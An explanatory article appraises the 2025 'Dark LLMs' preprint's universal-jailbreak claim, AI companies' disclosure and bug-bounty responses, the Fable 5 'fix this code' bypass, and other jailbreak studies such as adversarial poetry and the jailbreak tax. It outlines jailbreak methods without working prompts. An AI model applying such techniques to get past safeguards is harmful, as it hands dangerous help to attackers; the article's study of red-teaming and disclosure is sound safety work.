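# The 2025 "Dark LLMs" Paper and Its Universal Jailbreak Claim

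## What did the paper claim, and what evidence did it give?

*Dark LLMs* is a short research paper about how easily people can get AI chatbots to give them dangerous information. Michael Fire, Yitzhak Elbazis, Adi Wasenstein and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel posted it on 15 May 2025 to arXiv, where researchers share papers before peer review or without it. They reported that a single method got past the safeguards of nearly every chatbot they tried, and they called the companies' replies to this finding inadequate. They also warned of a growing class of models with no safeguards at all, which they called "dark LLMs".

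### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A large language model, or LLM, is the system behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, until it becomes good at predicting how a passage continues. It learns subjects such as chemistry and tax law without being taught them separately, because knowing them helps it predict text about them. It learns harmful material in the same way. Developers try to clean the text first, but Fire and colleagues point out that models still absorb instructions for bomb-making, money laundering, hacking and insider trading.

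So developers add two kinds of safeguards. One is further training, usually called alignment. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* illustrates alignment with a popular image of a many-eyed monster wearing a smiley-face mask. The mask represents the training, which teaches a model to decline a question but does not by itself remove the answer. The other safeguard is a separate program, an input or output filter, that screens what the user types or what the model writes back.

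A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer requests that its safeguards should refuse. Ben-Gurion University's *Proceed with Caution*, the university's first statement about the study, explains that jailbreaks usually exploit a conflict between a model's training to follow the user's instructions and its training to avoid harmful answers. The attacker sets up a scenario in which helping seems to matter more than refusing. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so the model will refuse again in a new conversation without it.

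People call a jailbreak "universal" if a single prompt works across many forbidden topics, such as drugs and hacking, or if the jailbreak works on many models from different companies. Fire and colleagues claim theirs is universal in both senses.

In the abstract, the authors themselves trace the basic weakness to the training data. As long as the data contain "dark" content, they say, models can learn patterns that let users get around the controls. This seems to conflate two questions. Bad training data explain why a model has something harmful to reveal, but not obviously why a particular prompt gets the model to reveal it. The university's account of competing aims explains that better. The authors ran no experiment that would separate the two questions, such as comparing models trained on cleaner and dirtier text.

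### What the team did

According to Ben-Gurion University's *Michael Fire* profile, Fire is a senior lecturer who founded the Fire AI Lab and works on safe AI, data science and security. Rokach is a professor in the same department. Their experiment takes up one paragraph of the paper, and the rest is context, warnings and a list of remedies.

The team began with a jailbreak that had been posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. They tested it on a group of leading models, including commercial ones, and found that many were still vulnerable. They then built a broader attack from it, which got past the safeguards in "nearly all" the models they evaluated. After that, they write, the models would respond to "virtually any query". The models also gave examples of illegal activity without being asked, often with step-by-step instructions. Ben-Gurion University lists theft, narcotics,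 insider trading and hacking among the topics. The team reported the flaw to several providers and found the results disappointing.

The abstract slightly blurs two findings. The Reddit method worked on "many" models, while the team's own version worked on "nearly all". That difference in wording is the only indication of how much the team's changes added, and without numbers it could mean one more model or a dozen. The researchers did not claim to have invented the universal jailbreak. They cite one that the security company HiddenLayer published in April 2025, a month before their paper.

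The finding about the old Reddit post is arguably the more embarrassing of the two for the industry. The attack had been on a public forum since the previous autumn, and anyone at a company could have read it and tested it in an afternoon. Missing it is therefore harder to excuse than missing an attack that nobody has published.

The seven months are counted from the Reddit post, not from the researchers' private warnings to companies. Counting back from the paper's appearance puts the post in mid-October 2024 or earlier. The basic idea had been public since then, but not the broader attack that the "nearly all" claim is based on. Fire and colleagues don't say when they reported to the companies or when the companies replied, so a given company may have had months to act before publication, or only days.

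### What the paper leaves out

Readers can check little of this from the paper. Fire and colleagues do not name the models they tested or say how many there were. They give neither the prompts nor the test questions. They report no attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the jailbreak is used. They include no transcripts, even censored ones, and do not describe any check that the answers were correct.

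"Dark LLMs" mentions ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, but only as examples of models that people use or that others have jailbroken, with citations to other people's work. Ben-Gurion University mentions ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of modern chatbots. These may be the models the team jailbroke, but neither text establishes this.

How the team accessed the models also matters. A company may sell access to a bare model through a programming interface while running extra filters on its public website, so a jailbreak that works on the bare model may fail on the website. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for testing models without the filters that normally surround them in use. Fire and colleagues write of getting past "safety filters", but they don't specify which products or versions they tested, or how they accessed them.

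A jailbroken language model can still produce fluent instructions that are wrong. For a question about insider trading, a vague or mistaken answer may be no worse than what a crime novel offers. For explosives or drug synthesis, the danger depends almost entirely on whether the steps would work. The numbered steps in the answers show that the models had stopped refusing, which is a real failure of the safeguards, but they don't show how much a criminal would gain. The paper also lacks a baseline. If the researchers had asked the same questions without the jailbreak, readers could see how many refusals the attack overturned and how many of the questions the models would have answered anyway.

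The researchers had good reason to withhold some of these details. They reported that the attack still worked when they wrote the paper, so printing the prompt would have given every reader a working tool, and most people who find a flaw of this kind would withhold it. The same reason applies to raw transcripts with usable instructions in them. But the researchers could have reported how many models they tested and how many of those the attack worked on without helping an attacker. Naming the models carries slightly more risk, since it would tell someone with the old Reddit post where to try it, but they could have used labels such as Model A and Model B, or named only the companies. They could also have taken their questions from a standard public list, and had a chemist or a security specialist grade a sample of answers, then published only the grades.

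Other researchers have summarized their evidence for a universal jailbreak in an abstract without including anything that could be used to carry out a crime. The security technologist Bruce Schneier reproduces that abstract in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*. The researchers jailbroke models by rewriting requests as verse, and they also claim that their method is universal. They report that they converted 1,200 harmful prompts from an existing collection into poems, tested 25 models, and had success rates above 90% for some providers.

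### How much "nearly all" could mean

The absence of a success rate may look like a technicality. It isn't, and some invented numbers show why.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a team sends 50 harmful requests to each of 10 models and announces that it broke 9 of the models. If the team counts a model as broken once it answers a single request, the overall success rate could be as low as 1.8% (one answer from each of the nine models, or 9 out of 500) or as high as 90% (50 answers from each, or 450 out of 500). More generally, if a team sends *n* requests to each of *M* models and *k* of the models answer at least one, the overall success rate can lie anywhere from *k*/(*M* × *n*) to *k*/*M*. Sending more requests to each model widens this range by lowering the minimum.

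Besides counting the broken models, Fire and colleagues write that these models answered "virtually any query". If that is right, the true figure is near the top of the range. In the invented example, the rate would be 81% if nine models each answered 45 of their 50 requests. But the paper gives no count to support "virtually any", and nobody outside the team knows whether it rests on thirty questions or thousands, or who chose them. The models themselves also supplied examples of crimes, and if some of the test topics came from them, the sample may lean towards topics they answer freely.

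The number of attempts allowed also affects whether a jailbreak appears to work. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, objects that evaluations typically record only success or failure, and so miss how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. In another made-up case, suppose a prompt works 5% of the time and each try is independent. After 20 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A tester who tried once would call the model fairly robust, while one who tried 20 times would call the same model broken. Fire and colleagues do not report how many tries they allowed.

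### Nearly all, every model, 100%

The claim became stronger as it was repeated. The paper's wording is "nearly all", but in Ben-Gurion University's statement, Fire says, "Every model we tested produced illicit and unethical responses". *Dark language models*, a report on the Israeli popular-science site Hayadan, gives a figure of 100%, which seems to be the only percentage anyone has attached to the study.

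The percentage is the easiest to reconcile with the paper. Hayadan applies it to cases "after the hack", so it covers only models that had already been jailbroken, not the share of models that the team broke. If nine out of ten models were jailbroken and those nine then answered every request, "nearly all" would correctly describe the models jailbroken, and "100%" the requests they answered. The figure may not deserve much weight anyway, because the English text looks like a machine translation (it calls Fire "Dr. Pierre"), and the university's English statement has only "consistently" where this text has "100%".

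"Every model we tested" is harder to reconcile with the paper, which says the attack compromised nearly all of them. Fire may have meant only the compromised models. The others may have "produced" something harmful without being fully compromised, or the team may have run more tests after writing the paper. Nothing published shows which explanation is right. The paper's wording is more cautious and carries all four authors' names, so it is the one to rely on.

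### What counts as a dark LLM

The paper's abstract defines dark LLMs as models "deliberately designed without ethical guardrails or modified through jailbreak techniques". This definition covers two quite different things. WormGPT and FraudGPT, the paper's examples, are products that their sellers advertise to criminals as having no limits. A jailbroken mainstream chatbot is an ordinary commercial service that one user has tricked for one conversation. Its maker can watch for the trick, patch it and close the user's account, but nobody can do this to a model running on a criminal's own laptop.

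Later, the authors use the term more narrowly, for the release of deliberately unaligned models, which is closer to the ordinary sense. *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, lists "cybercriminal-designed LLMs" separately from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and alter) that someone has retrained to remove the refusals. Unlike a prompt, that retraining makes a lasting change to the model.

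As far as the paper shows, the team jailbroke models that had safeguards to begin with. It describes no test of WormGPT, FraudGPT or similar products. The experiment is therefore evidence, though loosely reported, that mainstream safeguards were weak in early 2025. It did not test whether purpose-built criminal models are a growing danger. For the spread of such models, Fire and colleagues rely on two security-industry articles. They also cite a count of more than 15,800 language models available online by mid-2023, but that figure covers language models in general, the great majority of which were not built for crime.

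### One study or two

No peer-reviewed version of the paper seems to exist. An August 2025 copy of the computer science bibliography dblp lists Fire and colleagues' paper only under CoRR, its label for computer science papers on arXiv. A publication list on the site CSAuthors, *Michael Fire*, runs to December 2025 and also has only the arXiv entry for the paper, though it includes a journal article that Fire published on another subject that month. Neither list covers 2026, but no journal or conference version appears to have been published since.

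A later Ben-Gurion University article, *Clear and Present Danger*, could be mistaken for news of a second study. Undated but online by June 2026, it announces "a new study" led by Fire and Rokach that found vulnerabilities in every model tested, but it gives no title, journal or figures. The details it does give resemble those of the 2025 preprint: a method for bypassing safeguards, one major company that never replied and others that dismissed the problem, and a call for cleaner training data, stronger blocking and ways to make models forget. Most of the new material is commentary, mainly Rokach's remark that awareness has grown "over the past year" and that some companies now test their own systems for weaknesses. The article is most likely a retelling of the preprint, so treating it as a replication would probably count the same experiment twice, though a separate paper might still turn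 up.

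## How did the companies respond, and how are jailbreak reports handled now?

Before publishing, Fire and colleagues told several leading providers about their jailbreak. They wrote to companies directly and also used bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope. Security researchers call it responsible disclosure when the finder tells the maker privately, so that the flaw can be fixed before the details come out.

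The authors say that several companies never answered, while others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. Ben-Gurion University says that one major company never replied and others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. The accounts may differ because only one of the silent companies was major, or because some companies replied late. Neither account names the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which ones to ask for their side.

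"Out of scope" means only that a particular programme doesn't pay for this kind of report, while "non-critical" is a judgement about danger. "Dark LLMs" doesn't say whether the researchers tried the other channels. If a bounty desk points a researcher to the safety team and the researcher never writes to it, the company hasn't obviously behaved badly. If the researcher does write and hears nothing, the complaint is much stronger.

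When the Guardian covered the study in May 2025, it asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic for comment. OpenAI replied that its o1 model could reason about the company's safety policies, which made it more resilient to jailbreaks. Microsoft sent a link to a blog post about its defences. The Guardian reported no reply from the other three. OpenAI's answer leaves open whether the team's attack worked on o1. Reasoning might not have stopped it, since Fire and colleagues cite HiddenLayer's April 2025 attack as working on advanced reasoning models too.

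### Is a jailbreak a bug?

OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from its first bug bounty, which opened in April 2023. It offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws but nothing for getting ChatGPT to write malicious text, according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The company reasoned that model safety problems are not individual bugs.

Jailbreaks do differ from ordinary software bugs. An engineer can usually reproduce a bug, trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them and run a test to confirm the fix. A jailbreak exploits behavior the model learned in training, so there are no lines to rewrite. The same prompt may work on one try and fail on the next, and once a company blocks one wording, an attacker can try another. A company that paid for reports of every wording might keep paying for the same weakness indefinitely.

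Fire and colleagues answer that providers must patch jailbreak techniques as soon as they become known, and that this one was well documented and in open use. They seem right on that narrow point. A company with good reason not to pay for jailbreaks can still train its filters on the Reddit prompt and a few hundred rewordings of it, rather than leave a public jailbreak working for seven months.

There is disagreement about how hard such a fix would be. Google has defended its own exclusion of jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both have experience reporting jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

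### What the bounties cover

Two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI invited people to jailbreak ChatGPT agent, though nothing suggests that the paper was the reason. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that would make the agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. That August, the company's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first such prompt to work on GPT-5, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. The winning prompt had to work in a fresh chat without setting off moderation.

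These contests avoid much of the objection that a jailbreak isn't a discrete bug, because each submission is one prompt tested on ten fixed questions, and it either passes or fails. But "universal" here means only that the prompt works across those questions, on one model and in one field. A prompt that got the model to help with theft and insider trading would win nothing unless it also got the model to answer the biology questions.

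When OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it again put jailbreaks out of scope. Its examples of what it won't reward were rude language and information easily found with a search engine. It may still reward reports case by case if a flaw leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the biology contest into an ongoing private programme, covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants need the company's acceptance and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under these terms, OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology but generally not for ones that produce advice on money laundering.

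Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programs. In early 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offered no payment for harmful answers already available online or for problems Google already knew about. The second rule could exclude a finding like Fire and colleagues', since part of their point was that the attack was already known. In October 2025, Google started a dedicated AI bounty with rewards of up to $20,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it also excluded jailbreaks, though Google encouraged people to report them anyway. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, and Google does not promise to act on reports made through either.

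Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare Anthropic's two different schemes for jailbreak reports as they stood in August 2026. For jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into the scheme and sign an NDA that also covers flaws Anthropic has already fixed. For hacking jailbreaks of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, anyone may submit a report without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and warn other affected companies, but Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

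Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not give Microsoft's rules. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to a safety email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The message included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one person's account, but it names the company and the month, which Fire and colleagues' account does not. It also concerns the kind of alternative channel that companies had recommended to Fire and colleagues.

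Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent because acknowledging a danger in writing creates a record that could later help someone sue them. They offer no evidence that this explains any particular case, and a company with too few staff to answer reports would look the same from outside.

Fire and colleagues say their jailbreak worked on several companies' models. A researcher who reports such a jailbreak to one company under an NDA may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs that allow these warnings, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would pass a single report to every affected company. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into the center's process, though it depends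 on companies choosing to take part.

In Ben-Gurion University's later article, Rokach says that some companies now test their own systems, but that these efforts fall far short of what is needed. Rokach doesn't name the companies or say what would be enough. The bounty rules partly support the complaint. Bounty money has gone to jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, and Anthropic's open channel is for hacking. For most of the everyday crimes that Fire's team asked about, there is still no obvious way to be paid for reporting a jailbreak.

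### The Fable dispute

In June 2026, the reaction to a much narrower jailbreak was far stronger. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

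The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter in a call with the White House. Willison (2026) quotes The Atlantic calling the document the White House's report, but the White House seems to have received it rather than written it.

Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and through several manual steps they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair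 it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and argues that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other models could review code in much the same way. Anthropic's own tests were consistent with this. On 12 June the company had described the findings as a few known, minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

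Nearly all of this testimony comes from Anthropic, an expert it approached, and signatories. The expert, Moussouris, told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, and said that these signatories had not read the report. The testimony may still be accurate, and a rival lab with the same code could quickly check the claim about weaker models. But outsiders are again judging a jailbreak without seeing the evidence for it.

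The order may not reliably show how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was, either. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said Anthropic's choice of reviewer had itself worsened relations, because the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier to filter out risky requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic patched a reported jailbreak in under three weeks, much as Fire and colleagues demand, so Moussouris probably went too far in writing that nobody could meaningfully fix it. But the 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the fix also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers, which is close to what Moussouris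 predicted.

The jailbreaks alone don't easily explain the difference from 2025. If Fire and colleagues are right, their jailbreak worked for almost any topic on almost every model they tried, while Amazon's worked for one kind of request on a newly released model. Models had become far better at hacking by then, which is a good reason for more alarm. It must also have helped that the later report came from a company whose chief executive could call the White House. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise think outside pressure, more than the size of the risk, explains why Anthropic's channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks is so much more open than its channel for weapons jailbreaks.

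### Pliny's announcements

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking new models, also claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards shortly after its June release, according to SecurityWeek. Pliny used prompting methods that involved multiple AI agents and posted screenshots. The topics included cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. At the end of June, Anthropic maintained that the Fable jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

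In July Pliny announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. Since then, no developer seems to have publicly confirmed it, and no one seems to have tested it independently. As with Fire and colleagues' attack, it is reasonable to keep the prompt secret, but outsiders would need a success rate to judge the claim.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Software security has a common scale for rating the severity of flaws, but in 2025 AI companies had none for jailbreaks. A research team could therefore call a jailbreak deeply concerning while a company called it non-critical, and neither could cite a rule. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The group also wants a standard definition of "universal jailbreak", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

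The early draft that Anthropic published covers only hacking and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

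If the first score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner already detects it.

Fire and colleagues' attack mostly concerned other crimes, but the same questions help to explain the disagreement over it. The attack would score well on breadth, if their description is accurate, and the Reddit version would get the top score for being easy to find. The scale doesn't count how many companies' models one technique works on, which is half of what Fire and colleagues meant by "universal". The overall rating would then depend on the first score. If the answers gave a criminal nothing beyond what a search engine offers, the attack would rate zero however many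 topics it covered. A company that believed this would call the report non-critical, and Fire and colleagues published nothing that could prove the company wrong.

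## How was the study reported, and do other tests bear it out?

The Guardian's Ian Sample reported on the preprint on 21 May 2025, six days after it appeared. His article stayed fairly close to the paper. Its headline described "most" chatbots as easily tricked, which is a little weaker than "nearly all". Slashdot's *Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Giving Dangerous Responses, Study Finds* reproduces a long passage in which Sample writes only that the attack compromised "multiple leading chatbots". Other outlets worked partly from the Guardian's article, and some added things the researchers had not published.

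### What the press added

Abdullahi (2025) wrote in the TechRepublic article *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’* that the researchers had shown systems "such as ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude" could be manipulated. Fire and colleagues do not name the models they tested. The names may come from Ben-Gurion University's list of typical chatbots, which is easy to mistake for a list of the models tested. Abdullahi also says the jailbroken models could produce bomb-making guides. The paper mentions bomb-making as an example of what models learn from their training data, but neither the paper nor the university lists it among the answers the team got.

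The three names also appear in the OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry refers to "recent studies", so it may draw on other work that did name these models. The summary is labeled as AI-generated, and a notice tells readers not to report it as the OECD's official view. Readers could still mistake the entry for a confirmed result about the three products.

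Landymore's Futurism article, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, cited instructions for chemical weapons as an example of what the chatbots would provide. The paper never mentions chemical weapons. Landymore later describes an attack, published that April by the security company HiddenLayer, that did produce answers about such weapons, so the example may have come from there. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) called the preprint "a new report from arXiv", but arXiv only hosts the paper.

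Most of these are ordinary mistakes in fast reporting, but naming particular models does some harm. If Claude wasn't in the test, Anthropic took the blame for a failure that nobody had shown, and the 2025 study has no Claude result to compare newer versions with.

### What the experts said

Ihsen Alouani, who works on AI security at Queen's University Belfast, told the Guardian that jailbreaks could pose real risks. Alouani wanted companies to invest more in red teaming (attacking their own systems to find weaknesses) and in making the model itself robust, and asked for clearer standards and independent oversight. In the comments that Landymore repeats, Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University similarly wants organisations to treat LLMs like any other critical software, with rigorous security testing and continuous red teaming.

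Computerworld's *How ‘dark LLMs’ produce harmful outputs, despite guardrails* quotes a cooler reaction from Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who said the paper "adds more evidence to what many of us already understand". He called jailbreaks "not just likely, but inevitable" because an LLM predicts text that sounds right and has no enforceable rules inside it. In his view, an attacker nudges the model into a context it doesn't recognise as dangerous rather than breaking in.

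None of these three experts disputed the result, and no other named expert seems to have done so. But none of the three describes trying the attack, and the paper gave them almost nothing to check, so their agreement adds little support for this particular jailbreak. It shows that the finding surprised nobody who knew the field, which makes it more plausible that chatbots in general were easy to jailbreak. St-Maurice's comment about novelty comes closest to a criticism.

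The doubts about the evidence came from anonymous readers. One on Slashdot complained that the paper has no experimental setup or results section, reads like an opinion piece, relies on web pages and preprints, and acknowledges ChatGPT's help with editing. The complaint about the missing setup and results is serious. The others are weak, since many sound papers cite preprints, and using a chatbot to edit the prose doesn't affect whether the jailbreak worked.

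### Isn't it all online already?

Other Slashdot readers doubted that jailbroken chatbots do much harm, thinking people could find the same information more directly on the web. One had just watched a YouTube video on making nitroglycerin. Another pointed out that any good library covers drug-making and hacking, and that security professionals have to study hacking anyway.

In the statement from Ben-Gurion University, Rokach replies that newer models can "connect the dots" by combining innocuous fragments of knowledge into new harmful content. Unlike a library book, a chatbot can also explain a step again in simpler words, adapt it to the equipment someone has, or suggest why an attempt failed. Researchers can measure how much this helps by comparing a group given a chatbot with a group given only the internet.

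The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made this comparison for biology. It asked people without expertise to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one person in ten succeeded with the internet alone (an invented figure), about one in three would have succeeded with AI. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the institute adds that novices in its internal studies managed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

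The objection looks wrong for at least one very dangerous subject. It may well be right for theft or insider trading, which are closer to what Fire's team asked about, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison for those subjects. Hacking is different because a model can do some of the work as well as explain it. By late 2025, the best models completed about half of the UK AI Security Institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and models have improved a great deal since.

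### Are jailbroken answers any good?

A prompt that gets round a refusal may also confuse the model and make its answers less accurate. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Grading a bomb recipe takes an expert, so they used questions with known answers, namely mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse those. They then jailbroke the models with eight existing attacks and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

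tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the same model's accuracy before the team taught it to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answered, so an attack that often fails to get an answer isn't mistaken for one that makes the answers worse.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. One attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced a Llama model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%. Another, which fills the prompt with examples of a compliant chatbot, reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers also reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would refuse them. Two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy in this test fell by as much as 26%. In one example, a jailbroken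 model gave a confident-sounding solution to a smuggling problem but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack works and how much it reduces the model's accuracy. So even a documented 100% success rate for the Ben-Gurion attack would not show whether the answers were right. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *SoK*, which compared 13 attacks and five defences on a range of measures. The results often contradicted conclusions drawn from the success rate alone.

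More recent work suggests that the tax can be small. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that what it calls the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 2% when the model had its maximum time to think. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that its own jailbreaks drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of undoing safety alignment by altering the model itself, and one of them left models almost as helpful as before, with few extra errors. A skilled attacker can evidently get good answers, but it is unclear whether a prompt adapted from a Reddit post did so in 2025.

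### Other tests from 2025

HiddenLayer's attack is the one most similar to the preprint's. The company claimed that one technique got past the safeguards of "nearly all major frontier AI models". Unlike Fire's team, it named the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. But its summary gives no success rates, and it ends by advertising the company's own monitoring product as the remedy. This claim also became broader when it was reported, as SecurityWeek left out "nearly" in its headline, *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack*.

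The poetry study that Schneier discussed is much easier to assess. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 named models. Three of the same models judged all the replies, including their own, by majority vote, and people checked a sample. On average the models gave an unsafe reply to 62% of the poems, but the results ran from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the researchers printed the rate for every model, anyone can count how many models "fell" under different definitions:

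| A model counts as broken if it gave an unsafe reply to | Models broken, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| at least one poem | 24 |
| at least half of the poems | 17 |
| at least 90% of the poems | 6 |
| all 20 poems | 1 |

A team could truthfully report from these data that it had broken nearly all the models. But Fire and colleagues also claim that the models would answer "virtually any query", and only six came close to doing so.

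In Bisconti and colleagues' larger experiment, which used the 1,200 converted prompts, verse raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%, about a fivefold increase. The "18 times" in their abstract seems to come from a single model, Qwen3 Max. "Universal" somewhat overstates the results, since DeepSeek's models went from 10% to 72% but Anthropic's only from 2% to 5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose.

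The study has weaknesses too. It could count a reply as unsafe merely for going along with the request, so its figures don't measure how much useful help the models gave. Most of the researchers belong to the lab of DEXAI, an AI ethics company. Schneier disagreed with their decision to withhold the poems and later linked to a rebuttal. Still, this study reports numbers that readers can dispute.

The UK AI Security Institute provides the best support for the claim that an old public trick still worked. It has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested, each universal across topics, though not necessarily across models. In one test, an expert got past a leading system's biology safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Doing the same to a system released six months later took more than seven hours and a new attack. The Institute doesn't name either system.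 It credits part of the progress to the kind of training OpenAI described to the Guardian, in which a model reasons about the safety policy. But it found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack.

Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a biological jailbreak takes about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Theft, drugs and insider trading belong in the second category. If Fire's team mostly asked about such things, its high success is unsurprising.

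These tests make the general claim credible. In 2025 a single method could get past the safeguards of many leading chatbots, and companies did leave known weaknesses open. But the tests cannot confirm that the paper's particular attack worked, because each team used its own prompts on its own selection of models. For example, the success of a poem against Gemini is not evidence that a prompt from Reddit works. To repeat the Ben-Gurion experiment, another team would need the prompt, the questions, the list of models and access to the versions that companies were running in spring 2025.

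### Is it still true of newer models?

"Nearly all" no longer fits every leading model, at least on the most dangerous subjects. In the summer of 2026 FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four models on requests for help with chemical, biological and hacking attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the subjects tested. The team found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking either Grok or Gemini cost less than $300, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

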